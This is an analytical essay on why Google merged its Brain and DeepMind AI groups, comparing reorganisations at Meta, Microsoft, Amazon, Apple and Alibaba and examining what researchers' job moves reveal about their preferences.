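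According to TBPN Digest, Mallaby formally proposed the biography to Hassabis in the week ChatGPT went viral, and Hassabis told him, "This is war. They've parked the tanks in my front yard." *Book review*, on the forum LessWrong, quotes almost the same words from the book but dates them about five months later, which would be around the time of the merger. Hassabis may have used the image twice, or one of the dates may be wrong. Either way, Hassabis, who would run the merged unit, saw himself as in a fight with OpenAI and Microsoft.

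Sergey Brin also worked to fire up Google's staff after the launch, as Cai reported.

This evidence supports the management argument, though it explains the timing of the merger better than why people wanted one. DeepMind had already lost its bid for more autonomy in 2021, and Jeff Dean may have written his memo about fragmented resources before ChatGPT existed. Perhaps some people at Google already wanted a merger, and the emergency overcame the opposition.

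### What the announcements reveal

When Pichai and Hassabis announced the merger in April 2023, they presented it mainly as a way to speed up progress. A year later, when Google moved its remaining large-model teams into Google DeepMind, Pichai used the word "simplify" three times in his memo, referring to decisions, the company's structure and model development. He didn't mention researchers asking for these changes.

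Pichai's stated reason is weak evidence of his motives. Executives describe almost every reorganisation as a way to go faster, and he was unlikely to say publicly that he was merging the groups because people were threatening to quit, even if that was true.

Pichai also announced in the 2024 memo that he was combining the team that made Google's phones and other devices with the one responsible for Android and Chrome, and mentioned that he had already put the Search teams under one leader. He expected the hardware merger to speed up decisions and produce better products, much as he did for AI. AI researchers' love of big projects and the price of training runs don't explain that merger. Pichai was consolidating large parts of the company at the time, so his general approach to management probably had something to do with merging the AI groups too.

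But he also left a lot of research where it was. He moved "compute-intensive model building" but not the work on algorithms or quantum computing. Someone worried about the supply of chips would have made the same division, whereas an executive who mainly wanted control over researchers might have moved the theorists too.

### Mallaby's account of the merger

Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking to Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Mallaby credits Pichai with making the merger possible, and AI Book Review, a newsletter that summarises the book, describes Pichai as driving it forward. Dean or Hassabis could still have suggested the merger before Pichai pushed it through.

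The LessWrong reviewer found signs in the book of significant tension between Pichai and Hassabis around 2017, when Pichai seemed short-sighted about what AI could do. By the time of the merger they had a bargain that suited both, in which Pichai would pay for the compute and Hassabis would run the combined unit and concentrate on the science. Hassabis now calls theirs the most important business relationship in AI.

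He also brought DeepMind's strike teams, a way of working he had learned while making video games. Researchers first explore whatever they like, then, when the leaders decide, stop exploring and all move to a single shared codebase with a defined goal. DeepMind had built AlphaGo and AlphaFold this way, and Mallaby said that Brain had nothing like it. Mallaby thinks the merger, which many people expected to fail, succeeded largely because of strike teams, and points out that Gemini was beating OpenAI's models on benchmarks within two and a half years.

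This fits the management argument well because a leader decides when researchers lose their freedom to choose. Hassabis acknowledged that it was difficult. He told Mallaby that DeepMind had to move "from exploration to exploitation, from science to engineering, from research to products".

Mallaby may give strike teams too much credit. Google also had far more compute than before, and Dean, from Brain, was one of Gemini's two original technical leads. Hassabis was the book's main source, and he has an interest in crediting his own method. *Book review*, on the economics blog Digitopoly, also warns that the chapters on the 2020s lack the benefit of hindsight. Mallaby gave his interview in March 2026, a few months before Google missed its deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro.

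Millicosm's *Book Review*, a blogger's review of the biography, instead argues that Google turned to DeepMind because so many of Brain's best people had left. If so, researchers helped cause the merger by leaving, not by asking for a bigger team. One of the review's examples is the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, but he announced his resignation after the merger, so it can't be part of the explanation unless executives knew in advance. The inventors of the transformer are a better example.

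### Brin and Pichai in 2026

The August 2026 reorganisation also came when Google was behind. Anthropic had previewed its Claude Mythos model, and in Google's internal tests, its next flagship model trailed rivals at coding. Seven people who knew about Gemini's development told Cai that the reorganisation was connected with Google's attempt to regain the lead and its plans to make money from AI.

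Pichai used his formal authority to promote Koray Kavukcuoglu in 2025 and again in 2026. He told staff, "We have to accelerate all this work", as he had in earlier years.

Brin's influence was informal. According to one of Cai's sources, he used his standing as a co-founder to steer resources towards particular areas, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI gets better at building AI without human help. *诺贝尔奖得主让位，联合创始人布林复出*, 鲍's Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, says Brin and Kavukcuoglu had neighbouring desks in Mountain View. Brin backed Kavukcuoglu, but that doesn't show that he arranged the change in leadership.

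According to the same summary, executives were frustrated with Hassabis because he paid too little attention to business. He won a share of a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, but he decided to give AlphaFold away, so Google earned almost nothing from it. Someone close to Google denied any such tension and pointed out that Hassabis had led the launch of Gemini. His allies have also told Reuters that he didn't neglect the business.

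Cai's sources also described problems that the 2023 merger should have solved. Four people said that Gemini's several leaders disagreed and that compute was short, which left coding without enough resources. They also blamed bureaucracy for slow releases, according to 凤凰网科技's *外媒曝谷歌AI重组内幕* (2026), which retold Cai's report in Chinese. Putting everyone in one unit evidently hadn't made decisions simple. Google then gave one man the final say, as one would expect if executives thought that they hadn't consolidated enough, rather than that mergers don't help much.

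The Information treated the August news as minor because Kavukcuoglu was already in charge in practice and Dean, according to talk inside Google, had become less central to Gemini.

### The 2023 predictions

Six days after the merger, Modern Descartes published an essay predicting more direction from management. It also included a list of other predictions, several of which came true.

| Prediction | What happened | Result |
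|---|---|---|
| Cancelled projects | Google published no list of them | Unknown, though likely |
| Merged projects | Google combined its main language model efforts into Gemini | Correct |
| Staff moved to other work | Researchers joined Gemini, and more teams transferred in 2024 | Correct |
| Departures | More former DeepMind staff started companies | Correct, but the cause is unclear |
| Fewer middle managers | Google published no figures | Unknown |
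| Culture clash wipes out any gain in efficiency | Gemini took the lead at times, then fell behind | Unclear |
| More top-down direction | Leaders put many people on one project, but some teams kept their freedom | Mostly correct |
| Pressure to work on language models | Brin urged key staff to go all in on Gemini | Correct |
| Promotions based on business value | Google hasn't made its current criteria public | Unknown |
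| A greater restructuring | Google reorganised again in 2024 and 2026 | Correct |

Smith (2023), in *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind*, provides the best early figures on departures. Using LinkedIn, Smith found that 16 former DeepMind employees had started companies in the previous twelve months, compared with 7 in the year before. But the twelve months began before the merger, and investors were investing heavily in AI start-ups. The count also leaves out people who went to other employers and departures from Brain.

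People gave different reasons for leaving. One scientist wasn't sure his fundamental research would survive the push for products. Arthur Mensch, who co-founded the French AI company Mistral, thought DeepMind was "not innovative enough". Another founder wanted to release products faster than a large listed company would. Only the first is the kind of departure Modern Descartes meant.

The scientist's worry is also the closest thing to evidence that projects were cancelled, but it doesn't show that any were. Google DeepMind kept working on weather prediction, automated theorem proving and other subjects far from chatbots. Millicosm blames Hassabis for backing too many of them, whereas a wave of cancellations would probably have drawn the opposite complaint.

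The prediction about culture is the hardest to check. Hassabis told Big Technology that the merger was "going really well", but he was in charge of it. *Nothing is on Fire at Google* (Dias, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro led Artificial Analysis's index by four points and cost less than half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.6. By July Google was struggling with coding, and changing the training data hadn't fixed the problem. Cai described disagreements between Gemini's leaders, but nobody has shown that these divided former Brain staff from former DeepMind staff.

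The correct predictions of combined projects, transfers and some resignations are weak evidence for the argument, because almost any merger leads to these, whatever the reason for it. The predictions about language models and direction from above are stronger evidence, because they came from the view that managers now felt able to choose research topics themselves. Even so, managers may have wanted to choose the topics because compute was expensive.

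### Where researchers come back in

Some of Google's AI managers are also accomplished researchers. Hassabis is a Nobel laureate, and Dean and Kavukcuoglu did important research. Hassabis has told Mallaby several times that building Gemini isn't a distraction from research on general AI, because at this stage improving language models is scientific progress. If he believes that, he could have wanted the merger for scientific reasons.

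This is a good reply to anyone who thinks accountants took over the labs, but it is much weaker evidence that researchers in general wanted to merge. Hassabis's own views aren't entirely clear. The Millicosm reviewer thinks Hassabis had no interest in large language models, which is hard to reconcile with what he told Mallaby.

Researchers can also ruin a merger by resigning. Suppose a merger makes everyone who stays 25% more productive. The company breaks even if it loses people who did 20% of the work, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If the people who leave are twice as productive as average, losing only 10% of the staff cancels the gain. An investor told Smith that recruiters were offering DeepMind researchers salaries of $700,000 or $800,000, so executives had good reason to worry about resignations.

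However, resignations didn't stop Google from consolidating further in 2024 and 2026, though they may have affected the terms. Executives let some senior researchers' teams continue work unrelated to Gemini, perhaps partly to stop them from leaving. That would make researchers' wishes a constraint, as the management argument claims, but one that can still matter a good deal to the researchers who benefit.

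The best reply is that ChatGPT alarmed researchers as well as executives, and may have changed what the researchers wanted. Someone who was happy on a small project in October 2022 might have been desperate to join a big one by January. Sid Jayakumar, who spent seven years at DeepMind before founding a start-up, told Smith that morale was low among some of the researchers furthest from products, who were no longer doing the work the company had hired them to do. But he thought the change was right, and said he would have been more worried if the lab had kept its main focus on open-ended research.

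A merger soon after ChatGPT fits either account, but executives planned it in private, which favours the management argument. If Pichai had been responding to a change of heart among the staff, he would probably have wanted to ask them about it.

### Evidence that would settle it

Google's internal documents from the winter of 2022–23 would be the most useful evidence, especially Dean's memo and any reply from Pichai. The merger plans would show whether executives were worried about losing researchers who wanted a larger project. If the plans dealt mainly with late products and duplicated spending, and mentioned staff only as possible objectors, the management argument would be much stronger.

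Staff surveys would have to cover the months before and after ChatGPT, with separate results for Brain and DeepMind and for leaders and everyone else. They would need to ask whether people would give up choosing their own topics to get more compute, since nearly everyone wants more compute. If the share saying yes had jumped from, say, 30% to 70% by March 2023, researchers' wishes would be a plausible cause of the merger, provided executives knew the result before they decided.

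Transfer requests might be even better evidence of what researchers want. A Brain researcher who had a secure place on a small project but volunteered for the joint one before the merger was making a nearly free choice.

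## How other companies reorganised their AI research

Several other companies that recruit from the same pool of AI researchers as Google have also reorganised their labs. If researchers' wishes drive mergers, most people in the merged groups should have welcomed the change, whereas if executives merge groups to recover from setbacks, each company's mergers should follow its own setbacks.

### Meta's research lab from 2022 to 2024

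Meta moved FAIR within the company three times in about three years. The first move came in June 2022, when Meta broke up its central AI organisation. Jerome Pesenti, the vice president who ran that organisation, helped plan the break-up and then left. Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022) notes that Google and Microsoft also wanted AI used throughout their companies, "not locked away in research units". FAIR moved intact to the virtual reality division, but the move prompted many of its researchers to leave, as Goldman reported in *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say* (2025).

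ChatGPT reversed this trend, and in February 2023 Mark Zuckerberg gathered Meta's work on generative AI, which produces text and images, into a new product group under Ahmad Al-Dahle. He wanted to "turbocharge our work in this area", according to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023). Days earlier, Meta had released Llama, a language model built by FAIR, so FAIR and the new group both had a claim to the same technology.

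A third team was also competing with FAIR. By September 2023, many of the researchers behind Llama had left after a fight over compute with another Meta research team, which was working on a rival model that Meta later abandoned. According to Goldman, more than half of the Llama paper's 14 authors left within six months of its publication. The dispute is the best evidence from Meta that splitting chips between projects can hurt researchers, which was Jeff Dean's complaint at Google. But the Llama researchers may have wanted the chips for their own project rather than a merger with their rivals, and two of them left to start a much smaller company.

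In January 2024 Zuckerberg reorganised FAIR and Al-Dahle's group, GenAI, in what he described as bringing the two "closer together". Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, compared this with Google's merger the year before, but Meta was still referring to FAIR and GenAI as separate teams in 2025. The chain of command certainly changed. Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who led FAIR, now answered to Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, instead of its chief technology officer, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Pivots AI Focus to Product-Level Progress in Latest Restructuring*.

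Zuckerberg told The Verge that "a lot of the best researchers want to work on the more ambitious problems", but he was explaining why he had started talking about general intelligence, not why he had joined the two groups. In the same announcement he promised 350,000 of Nvidia's best chips by the end of the year, and Kahn thought much of the announcement was aimed at people Meta hoped to hire or keep.

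A former FAIR leader called the change a "blow". GenAI took over Llama. Former employees told Goldman that FAIR got less compute than the generative AI teams, and Meta wouldn't comment on how it allocated compute.

Goldman spoke to seven former employees, who may have been unhappier than the people who stayed, and even they didn't all agree. William Falcon, who did part of his doctoral research at FAIR, remembered it as a professor's job with more compute and more money, but he called that a "honeymoon period" and thought a return to products was natural. Erik Meijer, whose team Meta had laid off in 2022, said it would be great if FAIR disappeared. He thought companies should pay universities to do fundamental research instead of doing it themselves.

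### Meta Superintelligence Labs

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, and outside researchers criticised it as rushed and said its test scores might be inflated. LeCun later admitted that the team had used different versions of the model for different tests. He said that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined GenAI, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

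Meta first responded by splitting up its teams. In May, Cox divided its generative AI work between a products team and a unit called AGI Foundations, which built Llama. FAIR stayed separate, apart from one team that moved to the new unit. Cox wanted each organisation to have "more ownership" and to depend less on the others, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). Meta hoped the split would speed up its products, but it had given the same reason for bringing teams together in 2023, so that reason doesn't help much in explaining either decision.

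Zuckerberg reversed the split a month later, too soon to tell whether it had worked. On 30 June he put FAIR, the product teams and AGI Foundations into Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), along with a new lab to build the next generation of models. He made Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, Meta's first chief AI officer. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, reports that Zuckerberg's memo named 11 researchers whom Meta had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. She also warns that Meta's scientists might not like working for someone who isn't a computer scientist.

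Some of the new researchers had a lot of bargaining power. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, threatened to quit within days of arriving and signed paperwork to return to OpenAI. Soon afterwards Meta gave him the title of chief AI scientist, according to *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*. Meta may have planned to do that anyway. If his threat did prompt the appointment, it got him a better position after the merger had already happened.

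In August Wang divided MSL into four groups: FAIR; a team for products and applied research; an infrastructure team; and TBD Lab, a small group building the largest models. He also closed AGI Foundations, which had existed for about three months. Huang's *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months* described the plan shortly before it took effect. Wang told staff that reorganisations could be disruptive but that this one would let Meta reach superintelligence "with more velocity over the long term" (Goldman, *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*, 2025).

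LeCun now reported to Wang. According to The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang*, FAIR's job was to develop ideas that Meta could use in larger training runs. Meta had put all its AI research under one person but given its most important project to a small team. MSL is therefore a better example of executives centralising control than of researchers getting the large team they supposedly wanted.

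In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from MSL. The cuts hit FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams but spared TBD Lab, where many of the expensive new recruits worked, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). Wang argued that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". R&D World reports that insiders had considered the AI unit "bloated" and that FAIR and the product teams had been competing for compute.

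### LeCun's exit and Meta in 2026

News came in November that LeCun planned to leave. He complained that Wang had no research experience, and said of his new position, "You don't tell a researcher what to do."

LeCun also had a scientific reason to leave. He thinks that large language models are a dead end on the way to superintelligence, while Meta's new recruits were devoted to them. He wanted to build systems that learn how the physical world works from video and other sensor data, and his new company raised $1.03 billion to do so, according to Oreskovic (2026). So he might have left even if he had kept his old boss. He objected to the direction of the work and to who was in charge, not to the group's size. Very few researchers who dislike a merger can raise a billion dollars to start their own company.

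Meta kept reorganising in 2026. It created Applied AI, an engineering division that trains models and puts them into products, and reassigned about 7,000 employees to it. In May it cut about 10% of its workforce, disproportionately many of them managers. Tronco (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks*, reports that the new division frustrated some employees and that Meta later let some of them look for other work in the company. By September Meta was asking people in Applied AI whether they wanted to be managers again.

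Meta had also considered cutting some teams by up to 60% and giving the work to AI agents. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta cancelled a second round of layoffs when the agents did less than the company had hoped. Most of these employees were not researchers, but their experience helps test Wang's argument for fewer people and fewer conversations.

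MSL still ran Meta's AI in November 2026, when Meta bought Conductor, a start-up whose app runs several coding agents at once, to join MSL (Dina, *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel*, 2026). Researchers were still joining and leaving. Luke Metz arrived from OpenAI in August (Fried, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, 2026). Andrew Tulloch left in September, after waiting until Meta had launched its new Muse models and assistant, according to Albergotti (*AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, 2026).

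Meta's models had improved by then. In August its best model ranked above Google's best released model, whereas Llama 4 had been poorly received. The new structure may have helped, but Meta had also hired some of the world's highest-paid researchers and spent tens of billions of dollars on data centres.

### Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and xAI

Microsoft's deal with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing general AI on its own and had limited the size of the models it could train, according to Fortune (2025). Mustafa Suleyman, who had run Microsoft's consumer AI division since March 2024, called this "a big limitation". He formed the MAI Superintelligence Team in November 2025, after the restrictions had ended. Their end is enough to explain why Microsoft started then, without a change in what researchers wanted or a new management theory.

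In March 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, combined the consumer and business teams for Copilot, its AI assistant. He put Jacob Andreou in charge of them and narrowed Suleyman's job to building models, GeekWire reports. Microsoft had at one point offered more than a dozen versions of Copilot, which confused customers, according to Fortune (2026). In *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, Nadella and Suleyman also attributed the change to AI's move from answering questions to carrying out multi-step tasks. Suleyman also promised models that would make AI cheaper to run at Microsoft's scale, according to Neowin's *Microsoft reshuffles Copilot leadership as it doubles down on its superintelligence mission*.

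Microsoft merged its product teams but moved them away from the person building its models. Google did the reverse in 2024, when it moved the Gemini app team in with its model builders. When Microsoft created Suleyman's division that same year, it kept its much older lab, Microsoft Research, separate. A company can evidently try to build frontier models without putting all its researchers in one group.

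In December 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, put the team behind its Nova models into a new organisation with chip development and quantum computing. In a memo that Amazon published, he explained that the company often starts businesses wherever a customer first needs them and later decides where they fit best. He chose Peter DeSantis to run the organisation. DeSantis had spent 27 years at Amazon, much of it on cloud infrastructure. Rohit Prasad, who had led Amazon's AI work, was leaving, and the researcher Pieter Abbeel took over frontier models, according to GeekWire. Putting researchers with chip designers makes most sense if the company is mainly worried about compute.

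Apple broke up its central AI group. In March 2025 it delayed a promised upgrade to Siri, and that summer Meta hired away Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's work on large models. In December Apple announced that its head of AI, John Giannandrea, was stepping down. Amar Subramanya, who had worked on Gemini at Google, took over large models and machine learning research, reporting to Apple's head of software. The rest of Giannandrea's organisation went to two other executives.

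Elon Musk's xAI started in 2023 with a single research operation, so it had no rival groups to merge. The company itself combined with the social network X in 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026.

### Alibaba and the Qwen team

Alibaba, the Chinese shopping and cloud company, reorganised its AI work while its models were doing well. Its Qwen app passed 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch in November 2025. On 2 March 2026 the Qwen team released a set of small models that Elon Musk praised. Two days later Lin Junyang, the team's technical lead, and Yu Bowen, the head of post-training, announced their resignations, according to Caixin Global (2026).

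Alibaba's Qwen team was facing a possible restructuring as the company pushed to make more money from AI, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba's top AI scientist resigns as Qwen team faces restructuring* (2026). In *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* (2026), Willison reported hearing that Alibaba had put a researcher from Google's Gemini team in charge, but couldn't confirm it.

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, addressed the Qwen staff at an emergency meeting about 12 hours after Lin's announcement, Cheng reported in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*. Several younger researchers reportedly resigned the same day. "Qwen is nothing without its people," one team member wrote, according to KrASIA. The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him* lists Hui Binyuan, who led work on coding, among those who followed Lin. But Caixin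 Global dates Hui's exit to January, so slightly fewer people may have followed Lin than it first appeared.

Wu responded by centralising further. He and two senior technology executives formed a task force to draw on the whole company's resources for large models, according to Reuters' *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit* (2026). On 16 March he created a business group, Alibaba Token Hub, that brought several AI units together. A timeline from Caixin Global (2026) also shows that Alibaba's Hong Kong shares had fallen by more than 20% from a recent high. If the early reports are right, researchers left because of the prospect of a reorganisation, and their departure led to a larger reorganisation.

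### Setbacks, requests and copying

The table compares the main changes. Google is left out because its case is the one that needs explaining.

| Company and date | What changed | Who decided | Reason given | What had just happened | How researchers reacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, June 2022 | Split: product groups got most AI teams, and FAIR joined virtual reality | Pesenti and other executives | Get AI into products | Central teams had struggled to do this | Many left FAIR |
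| Meta, January 2024 | Partial merger of FAIR and GenAI | Zuckerberg | Build general intelligence | Llama's success, but many of its authors had left | A former FAIR leader called it a "blow" |
| Meta, May 2025 | Split of generative AI into two units | Cox | Speed and ownership | Poor reception of Llama 4 | Unclear |
| Meta, June 2025 | Merger of all AI groups into MSL | Zuckerberg | Lead in superintelligence | Zuckerberg had lost confidence in GenAI | Mixed: big names joined, and LeCun later left |
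| Amazon, December 2025 | Merger of model, chip and quantum teams | Jassy | Put growing businesses where they fit best | Head of AI was leaving | Unclear |
| Apple, December 2025 | Split of central AI group | Senior executives | Put teams with similar ones | Siri delay and loss of researchers | Unclear |
| Microsoft, March 2026 | Merger of Copilot teams, with model building separate | Nadella | AI was moving from chat to tasks | Customers were confused by many Copilots | Unclear |
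| Alibaba, March 2026 | Merger of several AI units | Wu | Speed up work on large models | Popular models, falling shares and resignations | Several had just resigned |

Most of the reorganisations, including the splits, followed some kind of trouble. Meta divided its teams after Llama 4 and merged them a month later, and Apple broke up a central group in response to its trouble with Siri. Setbacks seem to lead executives to reorganise, but not consistently to merge or to split teams.

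The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some companies reorganise so often. Suppose that a company restructures at random times, but as often as Meta did in 2025, when it had four restructurings in about six months. It would average two in any three months. The chance that at least one would come within three months of any given setback is:

1 − e⁻² ≈ 86%

A reorganisation soon after Llama 4 was therefore likely even if Llama 4 had nothing to do with it. LeCun's account of Zuckerberg's anger is better evidence of a connection than the timing is, though LeCun had fallen out with the company by the time he gave it.

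Requests from researchers are not among the reasons in the table. Where researchers' reactions are known, they were mostly unhappy, though unhappy people are more likely to resign and to talk to reporters. Meta reportedly offered some of the researchers who joined MSL more than $100 million, so their decisions to join are weak evidence that they liked its structure.

Meta, Amazon and Alibaba all put their largest models under an executive close to the chief executive, despite their different cultures. Meta's FAIR lab had been much like a university department, Amazon organises itself around customers, and Alibaba had given a young technical leader a great deal of influence. The companies differed on everything else, such as whether product teams or chip designers should work alongside the researchers. The cost of compute would explain this pattern well, because the work they centralised most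 consistently needs the most chips.

Copying would also explain the similarity. Executives at these companies watch one another closely and hire one another's staff. Meta merged groups nine months after Google did, and Microsoft set up a "superintelligence" team about four months after Meta. If the others were following Google, similar choices by five companies are not much better evidence than a choice by one.

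The sample also leaves out most of the companies that would be useful for comparison, because companies that keep two research groups and do well usually don't make the news as big reorganisations do. The effects of the chip shortage and of worry about OpenAI can't be separated, because the sample has only a handful of companies and all of them faced both.

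## What researchers' job moves show

Job moves should be better evidence of what researchers want than interviews are. Changing jobs can mean giving up colleagues, half-finished work and valuable shares, while complaining to a reporter carries almost no risk of losing them. If most researchers like large, centrally directed groups, we would expect them to stay in merged labs or leave for other big ones, and otherwise to leave for smaller places as soon as they can afford to.

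Most of the evidence comes from Google DeepMind in 2025 and 2026, when researchers had far better outside offers than at the time of the merger in April 2023. This evidence is a reasonable guide to whether people like working in the merged unit, but a poor guide to whether they wanted the merger.

### The departures of 2026

Noam Shazeer and John Jumper announced within days of each other in June 2026 that they were leaving Google. Shazeer went to OpenAI, and Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Demis Hassabis for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Neither has publicly explained why. Shazeer called it "a difficult decision to move on" and said he looked forward to working with OpenAI's team, according to RTTNews' *Gemini AI Project Co-Lead Noam Shazeer Leaves Google To Join OpenAI*.

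Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, doubts that Shazeer or Jumper left for money. Shazeer probably made hundreds of millions of dollars from the 2024 deal in which Google brought him back by paying a reported $2.7 billion to license technology from his start-up, Character.AI. Kahn, who has interviewed Jumper many times, thinks he left because Anthropic offered a better scientific opportunity. Science seemed to have become less of a priority at Google DeepMind, while Anthropic was planning more work in biology.

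These are informed guesses, and money can still motivate someone who is already rich. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing the month Shazeer joined, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?*. But his history suggests another motive, because he seems more frustrated with Google than with large projects. Before he first left Google in 2021, he is thought to have written an anonymous memo calling the company too bureaucratic, slow and afraid of risk. He later praised Gemini's single unified team, then moved to a lab with a reputation for betting everything on one project.

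The founders of Discovery Loop have said more about their reasons. Jeff Dean mentioned decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest, which Axios took to mean that he would have more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries outside a public company. That is a complaint about shareholders rather than big teams. The Week's *Google* (2026) reports that Cade Metz of The New York Times thought Dean had left for venture funding and the chance to run his own company. Oriol Vinyals gave a more personal reason, according to Constantin's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* (2026). Dean, who had recruited him to Google 13 years earlier, was now "challenging me to take the next leap".

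Less famous employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures: aggressive poaching by rivals, frustration at being behind, burnout, and the hope of getting rich from shares in a company about to go public. "There's a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs," one said. A Google spokesperson replied that people regularly move between technology companies. A few other employees resigned over Google's deal with the Pentagon.

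*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes a former engineer who said that people who joined before 2023 expected a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". This complaint is about the kind of work rather than the size of the group, and most of the other reasons have little to do with size either. The closest complaint to one about size came from the current and former employees who told Kahn that Google was bureaucratic. But Nolan spoke to only four people for one article and five for the other, and some may have been the same people, so the interviews can't show which reason was the most common.

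### The labs that researchers started

Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* on 2 December that Discovery Loop, which had 43 people, had raised $1.2 billion, or about $28 million per person. The investors included Alphabet, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Thousands of people applied for jobs within a day of the launch. Dean wrote that the team was already running experiments on the scale of much larger organisations and was at least ten times as productive per person as anything he and his colleagues had seen elsewhere. He was recruiting at the time and didn't explain how he had measured productivity.

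Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, is consistent with his old memo against splitting up people and chips. It has a single mission and, for at least its first year, computing power from Google, so he has given up the large staff but kept the pooled compute. According to GeekWire, the founders expect AI to let "a handful of people" do research faster than massive teams do today. If they are right, someone could have sensibly wanted a big team in 2022 and a small one in 2026.

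Other senior researchers have also raised large sums. David Silver, one of the main researchers behind AlphaGo, left DeepMind after nearly 13 years and started Ineffable Intelligence in London. It raised $1.1 billion in its first round at a $5.1 billion valuation, slightly more than LeCun's new company raised. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, both from Google DeepMind, launched Ricursive Intelligence in late 2025 and have raised $335 million. Siegler writes in *Google's Mind Is Now Less Deep* that Peter Norvig, a long-time head of research at Google, joined a new lab, Recursive Superintelligence, rather than starting one.

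Several founders said they left because they couldn't get enough compute for their own ideas. In The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, Andrew Dai describes showing Gemini photos of a board game in 2025 and asking who was winning. Gemini couldn't answer. Dai wanted to build a model that could, but decided Google would never give him enough chips, so he left and founded Elorian. Ioannis Antonoglou, who left in 2024 to co-found Reflection AI, thought Google was giving too little compute to post-training.

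Brain used to give each researcher credits to spend on chips in an internal market, where the price rose with demand. Researchers pooled their credits and borrowed from colleagues who were asleep or on holiday. Google still keeps some compute for individual researchers, but there is less of it when the company is training a large model. In 2024 Google paused some research projects for about three months because of one big training run, and some people abandoned their work. Dai said researchers who want more chips now often pick short-term questions that might help the next Gemini.

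Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, described the "carrot of compute" and the stick of having no chips at all, much as Modern Descartes had predicted that year. Meanwhile, well-funded start-ups can buy chip time from Google that its own researchers have to queue for. In August, Google announced that a new lab called Mirendil would use more than $100 million worth of Google's computing power, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*.

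Goldie's case comes closest to a free choice between a large group and a small one with the same compute. Google offered her more chips to stay, but she left anyway and later obtained about as many from other suppliers. She said this was a pleasant surprise, so she had probably expected to have less compute outside Google. She told Bloomberg that she no longer had to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission". But she also got a founder's stake in the company, and founders who failed to raise money are less likely to appear in the news.

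### Where most leavers went

Most people who leave Google DeepMind join another big AI developer rather than start a company. The newest figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks careers through public information. It followed 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies, excluding managers and executives. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the 12 months to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Nolan.

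Google DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. The table compares the company with its rivals. The retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that used LinkedIn profiles to find how many employees were still at each company after two years. Its figure for Meta covers the whole company. The last column shows how many people each company would hire per departure if it grew at the rate Zeki found and lost 10% of its staff each year.

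| Company | Hires per departure | Annual staff growth since 2022 | Still there after two years | Hires per departure if 10% left each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% | 16 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% | 11 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% | 4 |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | No figure | 64% | No figure |

If Anthropic starts the year with 100 researchers and 10 leave, it has to hire 162 to grow by 152%, or about 16 for each departure. With the same starting numbers, Google DeepMind would have to hire only 37, or about 4 for each departure, even if its staff were just as content. A high ratio of hires to departures may therefore just mean that a company is growing fast. The assumed departure rate of 10% is close to the roughly 9% a year that SignalFire (2026) found among engineers at large technology companies.

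Google DeepMind's fall from 12 to 2 may also look worse than it was. Google merged the groups in the second quarter of 2023, and if Zeki counted the Brain staff who joined the new unit as hires, the starting figure is too high. SignalFire's data don't suggest that people were rushing to leave. Nearly as many stayed for two years at DeepMind as at Anthropic, and more than at OpenAI. But SignalFire published the data in May 2025, before the worst of the departures.

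Google DeepMind probably gained specialists in language models and related systems, although Nolan's article calls the change a net loss. Zeki found that these specialists made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners. If the company hired two people for each one who left, however, it lost about 19 such specialists and hired about 31 for every 100 departures. Their share of the staff may still have fallen.

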